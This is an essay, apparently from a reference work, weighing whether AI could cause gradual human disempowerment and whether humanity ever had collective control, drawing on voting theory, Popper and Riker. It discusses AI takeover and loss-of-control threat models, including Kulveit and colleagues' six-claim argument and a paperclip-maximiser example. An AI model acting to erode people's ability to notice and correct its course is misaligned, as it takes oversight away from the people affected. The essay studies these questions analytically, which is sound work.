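# Two senses of collective human control: choosing outcomes and being able to correct course

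## Gradual disempowerment and the objection that humanity was never in control

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, states and culture through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. The idea comes from the study of catastrophic AI risks, where writers have mostly pictured a takeover in which one very capable system, or several together, turns on the people who built it. In the gradual version, firms, governments and individuals hand tasks over to machines because the machines do them better or more cheaply. Each handover makes sense to whoever makes it, but after many of them people have little say over the arrangements they live under.

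Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the American research institute RAND, has worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon on a model of how such an erosion might happen. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), he warned that "there might not be some clear, dramatic moment when we lose" agency, the capacity to set and pursue one's own aims. The loss could even feel like a relief, because decisions would seem to get easier until AI had shaped every option people have.

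A common objection to worries about gradual disempowerment is that humanity never controlled its collective future, and so has no such control to lose. One answer distinguishes two senses of "control": choosing how things turn out overall, and being able to notice a bad trend and reverse it. How well this answer works depends on exactly what each side is claiming. Those who worry about disempowerment start from a generous assumption about the technology.

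### AI that tries to do what its user wants

The assumption is that engineers succeed in making AI systems that do not work against their users. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called this property "intent alignment", meaning that an AI system is trying to do what its user or operator wants. His example of the opposite is a system that works to fill the long-run future with paperclips while humanity wants human flourishing.

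The definition of intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it succeeds. An assistant who mishears a date and books the wrong flight was still trying to help. The definition also covers only the relation between a system and whoever it works for, so it does not require that the user's wishes be good for anyone else. A debt collector's intent-aligned system tries to collect debts. If engineers solved intent alignment completely, every person, firm and public body that could afford it would have a capable system trying to carry out its wishes, and those wishes would conflict about as much as they do now.

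### The argument in six claims

Jan Kulveit and colleagues developed the concept of gradual disempowerment under that name in a paper published in January 2025. The machine-learning conference ICML accepted a version as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting a result, and this one makes its argument in six claims.

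The first is about the present. A societal system is a large arrangement, such as an economy, state or culture, that shapes many lives and that no single person runs. Kulveit and colleagues hold that today's societal systems serve people fairly well, in that they mostly reward and produce what people want. Economies and states aren't inherently guaranteed to do this, so something must be keeping it true.

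The second claim in "Gradual Disempowerment" is that people keep societal systems on course in two ways. They steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also keep them on course without trying to, because economies, states and cultures have so far needed human work and thought to function. This second influence, implicit alignment, is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

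Third, if AI replaces human labour and cognition, both supports weaken together. "Gradual Disempowerment" gives the example of a state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits. Citizens may keep their votes for a while, but the state has little incentive to ensure they are represented when their work no longer funds it.

The fourth claim is that societal systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and that AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. For example, a gambling company earns more from customers who cannot stop. Better AI tools for finding and keeping these customers will increase its earnings and widen the gap between what the market rewards and what people would want for themselves.

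Fifth, the systems are interdependent, so trouble in one spreads to the others that people would have used to repair it. For example, laws or a shared sense that certain jobs belong to people might protect human workers, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on swaying public opinion. Their economic power then shapes politics and culture, which in turn let them gain more economic power.

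Kulveit and colleagues draw their sixth claim from these five. If economies, states and cultures drift away from human preferences together, people end up disempowered, meaning they can no longer command resources or meaningfully affect outcomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss to be effectively irreversible. They think it could end in extinction, because keeping billions of people alive and well takes a large share of the world's resources, and people without influence may be unable to secure that share.

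The paper contains no experiment or attempt to measure how far the process has gone. The authors describe incentives and reason about where they lead, so the strength of their argument depends on whether those incentives are as strong as they say. The third claim matters most to the argument. Pensioners keep their rights and incomes although few employers need their labour, which suggests that law and custom can protect people who have stopped being useful. But pensioners live in societies that still need everyone else's work. The authors' case depends on what happens to such protections when almost no one's labour is needed, which nobody has observed.

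### From each to all

None of the six claims requires an AI system that disobeys, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough. Suppose a company's directors ask an intent-aligned system to cut costs, and it finds that most of the staff cost more than they bring in. The directors follow its advice, and their competitors do the same or lose business to companies that have. Kulveit and colleagues say decision-makers at every level face this kind of pressure, and they argue that those who give in to it eventually replace those who resist. The directors get the lower costs they asked for, but none of them asked for an economy in which wages no longer matter, or for the resulting change in the state's finances.

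Someone who finds this puzzling, because everybody's AI did as its user wished, may be committing the fallacy of composition, the mistake of concluding that a whole has some property merely because each of its parts has it. In a rush-hour traffic jam, every driver has complete control of their own car, yet they are all stuck in a jam that none of them chose or can clear. Giving them all better brakes would not help. Similarly, even if each person controls their own AI, people may not together control what all the AI systems bring about.

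Pointing out a fallacy defeats an inference, but the conclusion may still be true for some other reason. A hopeful reader could argue that capable, intent-aligned systems would presumably make good advisers and would answer honestly when users asked where things were heading. People who knew early and clearly that a trend was bad could then act on it. Advice can help in this way, as when traffic reports thin out jams by sending drivers along different roads. But an adviser helps most with problems that its user has the power to solve. A user who learns that the tax system and half the government need rebuilding is hardly any closer to rebuilding them. The hopeful reader therefore also has to assume some means by which many people can act on good advice together.

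### The objection

The motorway example is also awkward for those who use it, because nobody controlled the traffic beforehand either. Jams formed even when cars were simpler and drivers had only paper maps. If AI would take away collective control, it is fair to ask when humanity had it. The objection has the following steps.

1. For humanity to be disempowered is for humanity to lose collective control of how things turn out.
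2. Humanity never had collective control of how things turn out.
3. Nobody can lose what they never had.
4. So AI systems that do what their users want take nothing away.

Premise 1 defines disempowerment, premise 2 is a claim about history, and premise 3 seems trivially true. The conclusion covers only AI systems that do what their users want. This restriction matters because a misaligned system could take away much that people clearly do have, including their lives. With intent-aligned systems, each user keeps control of their own system, so the only control anyone could lose is collective control, which humanity never had according to premise 2.

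A defender of the worry might give up premise 1 and say that disempowerment just means living under outcomes that nobody chose. The companion objection is that, by this definition, markets, states and every major technology disempowered humanity long ago, because no one chose the worlds they produced.

The standard example is the spread of farming, which Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* attributes to competition. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen farming if they could have been asked. No one could have asked them all, because Stone Age technology gave people no way to coordinate across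 the globe.

The companion charge is that the argument proves too much. An argument does this when its reasoning, if sound, would also establish something plainly false. For example, if a medicine must be dangerous because it is full of chemicals, then water must be dangerous too. This criticism is useful because it can show that an argument is flawed without identifying the flaw, so the person criticised can respond in two ways. They can find a relevant difference between the two cases, such as the dose or the particular chemical, or they can accept the unwelcome result and deny that it is false.

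The second response is less absurd for agriculture than it would be for water. Assadi quotes the geographer Jared Diamond, who called the adoption of agriculture "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", and someone who agrees with Diamond might say that farming did disempower people. But this response greatly weakens the warning from Kulveit and colleagues, which is about a new and terminal condition. If humanity has been disempowered since the Neolithic, and has in that time eradicated smallpox and learned to feed eight billion people, then another episode of disempowerment is not obviously a reason for alarm.

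The objection and the companion charge thus apply to different meanings of disempowerment. If it means losing the power to choose outcomes, humanity never had that power. If it means only living with outcomes no one chose, the loss happened long ago and people survived it.

### Who has said that humanity was never in control

Premise 2 is older than the phrase "gradual disempowerment", and its best-known statements come from writers discussing other subjects.

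The computer scientist Edward A. Lee comes closest to the wording of the objection in his essay *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), which is about digital technology and its regulation. Lee attacks what he calls digital creationism, the belief that technology is the product of deliberate, top-down design. After forty years of writing software, he had come to see engineers as agents of mutation in an evolutionary process, in which their tools, their programming languages and the culture into which they release a product shape the result more than their decisions do. He borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that every Breton fishing boat is a copy of another boat and that the bad ones sink before anyone copies them, so in a sense the sea designs the boats. Lee suggests that Facebook may owe more to teenagers than to its programmers.

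He therefore answers the question in his title with a no: "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He gives two separate reasons. First, if "we" means humanity, the idea of 7.8 billion people controlling anything collectively is "patently absurd". Second, whoever steers technology is like a driver on a road network that changes with every turn of the wheel, so even a well-placed group with a clear purpose could not count on getting the outcome it wanted.

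Tom Murphy, a physicist concerned with ecological collapse, makes a broader claim about the whole human path in *The Ride of Our Lives* (2022). He compares humanity to children on an amusement-park ride whose car has "an ornamental steering wheel". He argues that any development that brings a short-term advantage spreads, because groups that decline it lose to competitors that adopt it. He applies this to fire and farming, and later to science, fossil fuels and the market economy. In his account, people debated these developments, but the debates settled little because those who opted out mostly disappeared. The founders of the AI company Mechanize have since made a similar argument about the automation of work.

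Lee and Murphy both stop well short of the objection's conclusion. Lee tells his readers not to give up. He writes that a society can nudge the process by educating the public or changing incentives, and that gentle nudging can redirect even a supertanker. Murphy thinks understanding the situation is the first step towards a strategy for avoiding the worst, and that people who have never steered might still learn to. Each denies that humanity chose its course and then urges it to change course. Unless they contradict themselves, they must be denying one kind of control and recommending another.

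Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite Lee's essay as an argument against the idea of losing control. They complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length seldom define control. They also find that most of these writers mean control of the AI systems themselves, whereas people care at least as much about control over things like a reliable supply of food. If so, both those who worry about losing control and those who don't may have been using the term without defining it.

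### Two senses of control, and the premise at stake

A group can control its future in two senses. It has authorship of outcomes if it chooses an overall result and brings that result about. It has corrective capacity if it can notice that things are going badly and reverse or redirect them, even if it never chose where they were heading.

The distinction can be used to challenge premise 1. Someone who relies on it can grant Lee and Murphy premise 2, so long as "control" there means choosing outcomes, and need not dispute premise 3. They deny that disempowerment consists in losing that kind of control. On this view, AI threatens people's ability to correct course, which they may have had all along without choosing where history went.

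Some of the literature on AI risk already leans towards defining control as the ability to correct course. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could cause an existential catastrophe, sets two conditions for the permanent disempowerment of surviving humans. They must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must permanently lack any realistic means of regaining it. Neither dependence on machines nor a temporary delegation of decisions meets that standard. Kulveit and colleagues raise a doubt about corrective capacity when they consider whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "not necessarily", because each societal system people might use to resist is under pressure from the others.

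Another reply to the objection concerns premise 3. Even if people cannot lose what they never had, they can lose the chance to have it. Assadi thinks that advanced AI might allow humanity to choose its future for the first time. For instance, some group of people could settle the goals of the machines that run a civilisation, and those goals need not change as human generations do. If so, a badly handled transition could deprive humanity of control that it was about to gain. This reply uses only the first sense of control, so it does not need the distinction between the two senses, but its defenders must show that the chance is real.

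The objector can accept the second sense and revise premise 2 to say that humanity never had corrective capacity either. Lee's reasons give this version little support, since he believes in nudging, but Murphy's might give it more. If a society that refuses an advantageous technology loses to its rivals, then a society that gives one up to repair the damage would seem to lose in the same way.

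## Control as choosing outcomes, and how much of it humanity has had

Authorship of outcomes, the first sense of control, has three conditions. A group must be able to form a choice as a group, beyond what each member wants. It must choose among overall results, such as kinds of economy or ways of life, and not only among the small steps that lead to them. It must also have the power to bring about the result it chose, because getting that result by luck does not count as authorship.

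A village beside a river could meet all three conditions by comparing a future with a reservoir to one with open farmland, voting for the reservoir, and building it. The villagers would fall short if they met but reached no decision, or if nobody called a meeting and each household dug its own well until one summer all the wells ran dry. Their vote would also achieve little if a richer town upstream then diverted the river.

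Humanity is in a worse position than the village on every count. Majorities can want inconsistent things, large social orders grow without anyone choosing them, and competition puts groups that choose differently from their rivals at a disadvantage. Each of these facts partly supports the claim that humanity never controlled how things turned out, but some support it better than others.

### Majorities that go round in circles

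In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Condorcet noticed that a majority's preferences can be inconsistent even when every voter's are consistent. Suppose three groups of equal size must choose among options A, B and C. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

If they vote between A and B, A wins by two groups to one. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Each option loses to another, so no option is what "the majority" wants most. The outcome then depends on the order of the votes, and whoever sets that order can pick the result. If the groups first decide between A and B and then put the winner against C, C wins. If they start with B and C and then put the winner against A, A wins.

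With three voters, each equally likely to hold any of the six possible rankings of three options, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 6 per cent) produce a cycle. The figure rises to about 9 per cent for a very large electorate, and rises further with more options.

Changing the voting rule would not fully solve this problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy a short list of modest-looking requirements when there are three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists five. The rule must accept any rankings that individuals might have, respect their unanimous preferences, and not simply follow one person's preferences whatever the others want. Its ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, and it must always produce an ordering of the options, never a cycle. Majority voting on pairs of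 options meets every requirement except the last.

Groups can still make decisions by using rules that break one of the requirements. Most ordinary elections break the one about pairs of options, which is why a candidate with no chance of winning can change who wins by splitting a rival's vote. This is a problem for authorship because two reasonable rules can turn the same individual wishes into different results, and there may then be no good answer to what the group really chose.

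In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved a more alarming result about policies that vary in at least two ways, such as a budget that divides money between schools and roads. If each voter has an ideal policy and prefers policies closer to it, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless some policy would win or tie against every alternative. Such an unbeatable policy rarely exists, because the voters' ideals would have to balance around it almost perfectly. McKelvey later proved a similar result under much weaker assumptions about what voters want.

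Suppose, for example, that Ann, Ben and Cara sit on a town council. Ann wants to spend 10 million on schools and 10 million on roads, Ben wants 16 and 10, and Cara wants 13 and 15. The current budget is 13 for schools and 12 for roads, and someone proposes three changes in turn.

| Schools, roads (millions) | Distance from Ann's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Cara's ideal | Who prefers it to the budget before |
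|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, 12 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | (current budget) |
| 13, 9 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 6.0 | Ann and Ben |
| 18, 12 | 8.2 | 2.8 | 5.8 | Ben and Cara |
| 8, 17 | 7.3 | 10.6 | 5.4 | Ann and Cara |

A council of three might amend its budget in a series of votes, each passing two to one, and end up with a budget that all three councillors like less than the original. It would be odd to say that the council had chosen that outcome.

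But the councillors in this example are very short-sighted. If Ann could see the later votes coming, she would not support the first change. The agenda is also unusual, because someone has chosen each proposal to move the council away from the centre. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, showed that a series of votes is generally much easier to move towards the centre of opinion than away from it. It concluded that plausible agendas will probably produce results in the central area, even though McKelvey's theorem shows that majority voting could lead elsewhere.

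Cycles also disappear if voters agree on how the options line up, even when they disagree about which is best. Suppose everyone places three tax rates on a line from low to high, and each voter likes a rate less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, at least when the number of voters is odd. Morreau (2014), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, points out that no such line fits the rankings in Condorcet's example. The middle option of three could not be anyone's last choice, but A, B and C are each the last choice of one group.

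In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie reviewed studies of how people rank candidates and policies, and found that cycles were rare. William Riker had used the theorems to argue that elections cannot reveal a popular will, and had presented several historical cases as cycles, including disputes over slavery in the United States before the Civil War. Mackie re-examined these cases and argued that in almost every one the evidence did not show a cycle.

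His evidence comes from legislatures and electorates, where parties and established procedures have usually narrowed the options to a few familiar ones. A choice among whole futures for humanity would have many more dimensions, and nobody knows how people would rank them. Still, voting theory gives little reason to think that large groups cannot form a choice. Humanity has a more basic problem than voting cycles, which is that it has no body in which everyone votes. The closest is the United Nations General Assembly, which gives each member state one vote regardless of population and passes mostly non-binding resolutions. Humanity as a whole has hardly ever tried to meet the first condition, though countries and cities meet it fairly often.

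### Order that nobody designed

Even a group with a good voting system chooses only the outcomes it votes on, and people have never voted on most of the arrangements that shape their lives. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Two centuries later, the economist Friedrich Hayek took the phrase as the title of an essay about such things as language, money and markets. These depend on the actions of millions of people, none of whom set out to create the whole.

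Hayek's best-known example, from *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is a tin shortage. Suppose a source of tin is lost. The price rises, so manufacturers use less tin, and some switch to other materials. Those materials then become more expensive, and their users look for substitutes too. The whole economy adjusts to the shortage, although very few of the people involved know about it and each chooses only how much of something to buy.

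Hayek saw this as a reason to admire markets. He thought no planner could gather the scattered knowledge that prices draw on, so a planned economy would work worse than an unplanned one. But the same mechanism can produce results that nobody admires. Households that each dig a sensible well can together drain the groundwater they share. Whether the overall result is good or bad, people choose their individual steps without having considered it, so the second condition of authorship is not met.

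People can still choose parts of an order that they did not design. Nobody invented Turkish, but in 1928 the Turkish parliament replaced the language's Arabic script with a Latin one. Markets grow up around laws about property, contracts and companies, and legislatures write many of those laws. Hayek accepted that a spontaneous order could grow out of rules that people had made deliberately. A parliament that lets investors limit their liability for a company's debts has chosen a feature of the whole economy, though it cannot know which companies will form or what they will make.

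Ferguson's remark therefore supports a narrower claim than the objection depends on. It is good evidence that no one designed the economy or culture people now live in, but it doesn't show how much of either they could change if they decided to.

### Competition and the ship's captain

Even if a group agrees on an overall result, it may lack the power to bring it about, because rivals who want something else may defeat the group or buy it out.

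Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs a safety and governance team at Google DeepMind, proposed a general explanation of this kind in 2015, while trying to settle a dispute about whether technology drives history. Scholars who study a single invention closely tend to find people arguing and making choices, while those who study centuries find trends that no one's choices seem to have altered. Dafoe thinks both can be right at their own scale. A community can live largely as it likes for a while, but it needs resources to keep going and may eventually have to defend itself. If a neighbour adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, the community must adopt it too or lose out, as foragers lost out to farmers. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe granted that technology only opens a door, but said "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

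Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose rulers restricted firearms in the seventeenth century. Guns had been common in the wars that brought those rulers to power. In Dafoe's telling, they gathered the gunmakers in one place and paid them to stop, until the country had largely lost the technology. Historians disagree about how far Japan really gave up the gun, but its weapons fell far behind the West's. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and cannon to demand that Japan open itself to trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Japan's rulers had made a real choice and kept to it for two centuries, but they could do so only until a stronger power interfered.

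The example also shows that the pressure varies. The sea protected Japan for a long time, as 80,000 Hours' interviewer Rob Wiblin remarked, and a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that the structure of the international system affects how hard states compete, and so how willing leaders are to speed up the adoption of new technology. They think countries adopt it partly to avoid attack or coercion. If so, a less threatening world would leave countries more room to choose, and Dafoe himself says military competition has declined greatly in modern times.

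The founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate all work, make a far stronger version of the argument. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, rather than a ship's captain who can choose a destination. People can put barriers in the stream's way, but the water will still reach the valley floor. They argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone decides now, and that these include AI that replaces human workers entirely.

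They offer three kinds of evidence. First, inventors often arrive at the same thing independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Second, isolated societies develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than ten thousand years, yet both had irrigation, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Third, attempts to hold back a really useful technology tend to fail. Britain once banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the policy collapsed within five years.

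The evidence about inventors is sound, but it doesn't prove enough to support the essay's argument. It shows that the telephone did not depend on Bell. But Bell and Gray worked in the same country, under the same patent law, and hoped to sell to the same customers. When many people look for something and expect a reward for finding it, one of them will probably find it. The evidence doesn't show whether a society could decide not to look, or not to offer the reward.

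*Technocalvinism* (Drago 2025) disputes the evidence for convergence. Luke Drago points out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago replies that they could have used wheelbarrows or handcarts, and that the Incas loaded cargo onto their llamas' backs rather than having them pull carts. Both Drago and the founders of Mechanize have a commercial stake in the dispute. The Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement, and Drago co-founded Workshop Labs, which builds AI meant to assist people rather than replace them.

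A determinist could answer that wheeled transport reached Mexico in the end. Drago objects that this answer makes determinism unfalsifiable, since any missing technology might still turn up later. The objection is fair if the determinist's claim has no time limit. Dafoe's version is easier to test, because it predicts that a society will adopt a powerful technology once it meets rivals who have it. The wheel fits that prediction well, since Mesoamericans could do without carts until the Spanish conquest brought them into contact with people who used them. So the example counts against Barnett and colleagues' claim that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, but it does little to show that societies in contact with each other are free to choose.

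The dispute over how much control humanity has had depends on which technologies count as evidence. Barnett and colleagues admit that governments have restricted nuclear power, but say this was easy because people could burn coal or gas instead. They think nuclear weapons are a better test because nothing could replace them, and many countries built them. They also admit that human cloning looks like a counterexample, but say any competitive advantage from it would take decades or centuries to appear. They conclude that people cannot prevent a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

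Drago notices that this is much narrower than Barnett and colleagues' original claim about all technologies. He also suspects that they decide which advantages are overwhelming by looking at which technologies people built. He offers renewable energy as a counterexample. Governments subsidised solar and wind power because people could see the harm that fossil fuels were doing, and renewables have since become competitive on cost. Barnett and colleagues could reply that energy is a field in which they allow some choice. The Apollo programme, which Drago also cites, is harder for them to explain. The American government spent enormous sums to reach the Moon well before ordinary economic incentives would have taken anyone there, so it changed the order in which technologies arrived.

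Dafoe is more cautious about this kind of steering. He told 80,000 Hours that choosing between two technological paths requires seeing that both are workable and then predicting where each will lead. Both tasks are hard, and someone who could reliably do even the first could build a very profitable business. He still thinks the idea is important, and says that work on AI safety depends on it.

The essay also drew a hostile response on the forum LessWrong. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, Kulveit, the lead author of "Gradual Disempowerment", accused the essay's authors of rationalising harmful work. Some replies to his post deal more directly with the essay's evidence. One commenter observed that the world has fewer nuclear weapons now than at the height of the Cold War, and that governments have refrained from using them, which suggests that some steering is possible. Another pointed out that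 China kept silk-making from spreading westwards for several centuries, although foreigners had strong reasons to want the technique.

Both examples show that people can influence how widely a technology spreads, how much of it there is and what anyone does with it. Neither shows a society giving up a powerful technology. China guarded silk because the monopoly was profitable, and the nuclear powers still have their weapons. Barnett and colleagues concede some of this influence when they say that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible". This is a large concession, because when and how a technology arrives makes a great difference to the people who live with it. A commenter on Kulveit's post compared this to stopping a car, where passengers strongly prefer braking gently to hitting a wall.

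Kulveit grants that humanity is "not currently a very coordinated agent", but says the essay ignores the possibility that this could change. Japan faced American warships, and a firm faces other firms, but humanity as a whole has no rival. Competition constrains it only because its groups compete with each other. A world government or a sufficiently strong agreement among states could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage. But such a change might take centuries, while the automation of work might take only decades. Competition therefore explains well why humanity has not chosen its future so far, but it is a much weaker reason to think that humanity never could.

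### How much of the premise survives

The Mechanize essay overstates its case, but this does not show that humanity has been in charge, because history can be open without anyone having chosen its course. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A different officer might have passed the warning on, with terrible consequences. The outcome depended on one man's judgement, so it was not fixed in advance, but humanity did not choose it. Someone can therefore accept the objection's second premise without believing that the future is fixed.

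Groups of people have chosen large outcomes and brought them about, so the premise is false if it means that people have never had this kind of control. In 1961 the American president proposed landing a man on the Moon within the decade, and astronauts landed there in 1969. In 1959 the governing assembly of the World Health Organization resolved to eradicate smallpox, and in 1980 it declared the disease gone. The treaty that protects the ozone layer is another example. The smallpox campaign is an especially strong counterexample because almost every government in the world took part and the result affected everyone.

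Authorship of this kind is partial, though, as the United States Constitution shows. A few dozen men drafted it in 1787, and state conventions ratified it. They chose an overall framework for government and got it, but women and enslaved people had almost no say. The framers also didn't choose, or always foresee, how people would behave under the new rules. Many of them distrusted political parties, yet parties were running the government within about a decade.

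Full authorship would mean that humanity as a whole compared the overall directions it might take, chose one, and brought it about. Nothing in the historical record comes close, and even writers who think this could happen place it in the future. *The Choice Transition* uses the term "deliberate steering" for far-sighted effort on behalf of large-scale preferences, taking account of forces that have not yet emerged. The essay suggests that the moment when such steering gains lasting influence could be a turning point comparable to the Industrial Revolution. It also holds that people cannot yet coordinate well enough to choose their path fully, though they are not entirely blind.

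So the second premise of the objection is true only of full authorship. AI cannot take away full authorship, because humanity never had it, but people could still lose the partial authorship they have exercised. They would lose some of it if governments could no longer run anything like the smallpox campaign, or if voters could no longer change the laws on which their economy rests.

One could still object that this loss is small compared with the one people fear. Partial control over outcomes has mostly belonged to particular governments and the people with influence over them, and it has extended to only a small share of what happened. Nobody planned the Industrial Revolution, the growth of cities or the fall in birth rates that followed, and each of these changed ordinary lives more than the Moon landing did.

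## Control as the ability to notice and reverse a bad trend

Nobody planned the growth of cities, but people may still have been able to change its course once they saw where it was heading. The idea of corrective capacity, the second sense of control, is older than the debate about AI. Versions of it appear in the philosophy of action, democratic theory and the study of technology.

### The driver who never touches the brake

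In "The Problem of Action" (1978), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is happy with its speed and direction, so he never touches the controls. Frankfurt holds that the car is still under the driver's guidance, because the driver is "prepared to intervene if necessary" and can do so fairly effectively.

Frankfurt was trying to explain what makes a bodily movement an action. Donald Davidson's well-known answer is that a movement is an action if the right beliefs and desires caused it, but Davidson himself saw a difficulty. Suppose a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought horrifies him so much that his hands go weak and he drops the rope. His desire and belief caused the movement, but he did not let go on purpose. Di Nucci, in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*,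 argues that such cases trouble people because the climber has lost control. Frankfurt's theory makes control the test of action, and a person has control if they guide the movement while it happens.

Di Nucci concludes that someone can be in control of a thing without actively controlling it. The driver needs to be both ready and able to intervene. He is no longer ready if he falls asleep, and no longer able if someone has cut the brake cable. On an easy hill, the car would follow the same path in either case as it would with an alert driver and working brakes, so an observer could not tell from the path alone whether anyone was in control.

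Frankfurt also noticed that some movements adjust themselves without anyone guiding them. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen to compensate, but the person does not guide the movement. Hayek's tin market likewise adjusts to a shortage without any group deciding that it should. Such adjustment is useful, but it does not count as corrective capacity, because a group has that capacity only if it could make the correction itself.

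*The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises several recent versions of Frankfurt's theory and recommends the approach of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. But this dispute is about what separates actions from other movements, so someone could reject Frankfurt's answer and still agree that the coasting driver is in control of his car.

### Removing bad rulers

Unlike an individual, a group has to act through institutions. Karl Popper (1945) argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* that political philosophers since Plato had asked the wrong question about these institutions, "Who should rule?" Answers such as "the best" or "the wisest" don't help, because nobody recommends rule by the worst and nobody knows how to guarantee good rulers. He thought the question also assumes that rulers will have unchecked power. He proposed asking instead how people can organise institutions so that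 bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage.

He therefore divided governments into two types. The ruled can get rid of some governments without bloodshed, for example through a general election. They can get rid of the others only by a successful revolution, "that is to say, in most cases, not at all". Popper called the first type democracy and the second tyranny, though he said that his argument did not depend on the labels.

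In this theory, citizens use majority votes to control who stays in office. Popper wrote that the people "never rule themselves in any concrete, practical sense", although they can influence their rulers by threatening to dismiss them. He therefore accepted something close to the claim that people have never been in control, as applied to the citizens of a single state, but he still saw a great difference between living in a democracy and living under a tyrant.

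Popper thought that people who cannot dismiss their rulers lose the chance of peaceful reform. He preferred a bad policy in a democracy, as long as people could work to change it, to a wise policy under a tyrant. In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) added that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces Popper's defence of democracy largely to his views on scientific method. He held that scientists can never prove a general theory true but can discover that it is false. Voters are in a similar position if they cannot say which policy would be best but can tell, after living under one for a few years, that it has failed. Popper quoted the Athenian statesman Pericles, who said that few people may originate a policy but all can judge it.

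Popper's standard led him to oppose proportional representation, which people often defend on the grounds that a parliament should mirror the voters' opinions. He objected that it tends to produce coalitions, and that a party that has lost votes may stay in office by finding a small partner. This can happen, but he overstated the risk. In 1998, German voters removed both parties in the governing coalition under a largely proportional system.

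A more serious difficulty is that voters might use their power of dismissal only once. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* raises the case of rulers who believe in democracy and lose office, perhaps to people who do not. If the new rulers take away the power to dismiss them, voters keep little control because they can't correct their course again. Popper admitted that no method of avoiding tyranny is foolproof. He compared institutions to fortresses, which must be well designed and well manned, and he relied on social traditions to stop those in power from destroying the institutions.

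### Riker's popular veto

William Riker's *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) reached a conclusion like Popper's by a different argument. The book contrasts two views of elections. As Riker used the terms, populism holds that an election reveals what the people want and that the government ought to do it, while liberalism holds that an election only has to let voters reject officials they disapprove of.

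Riker rejected populism because of Arrow's and McKelvey's theorems. *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control* (Ingham, 2013) quotes him as writing that populism fails because it is "empty", not because it is morally wrong. If voting does not reveal a popular will, nobody can obey one. Riker also called election results arbitrary. *Can populism be defended?* explains that he meant they cannot reflect the true structure of voters' preferences, because they also depend on the voting rule. He did not mean that they are random or unpredictable.

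According to Riker, citizens have "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto" over officials (quoted on the blog Café Hayek in *Quotation of the Day*, 2021). He thought this veto had at least the potential to prevent tyranny and make officials responsive. Without it, officials could ignore the people they govern and still stay in office.

In *Plebiscitarianism against democracy*, a chapter of the book in which he disputed Riker's historical cases, Mackie argues that this liberalism fails too. One problem is that if election results cannot reflect what voters want, neither can an official's defeat. Suppose an official has a 50 per cent chance of losing the next election whether she governs well or badly. The voters can remove her, but the risk of losing gives her no reason to govern well.

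Voters can agree to remove an official without agreeing on who should replace her, partly because removal is a choice between only two options. With three or more options, majority preferences can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 2003, California asked voters whether to remove their governor, Gray Davis, and asked separately who should replace him. About 55 per cent voted to remove him, but no replacement candidate won a majority.

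The veto can be useful even when it is unreliable. If an official has a 60 per cent chance of losing after governing badly and a 40 per cent chance after governing well, governing well raises her chance of staying in office by 20 percentage points. But performance must actually affect the chance of dismissal, which is hard to reconcile with the most sceptical parts of Riker's argument. His popular veto is more believable if voters' preferences are usually as orderly as Mackie thinks.

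### Authors and editors

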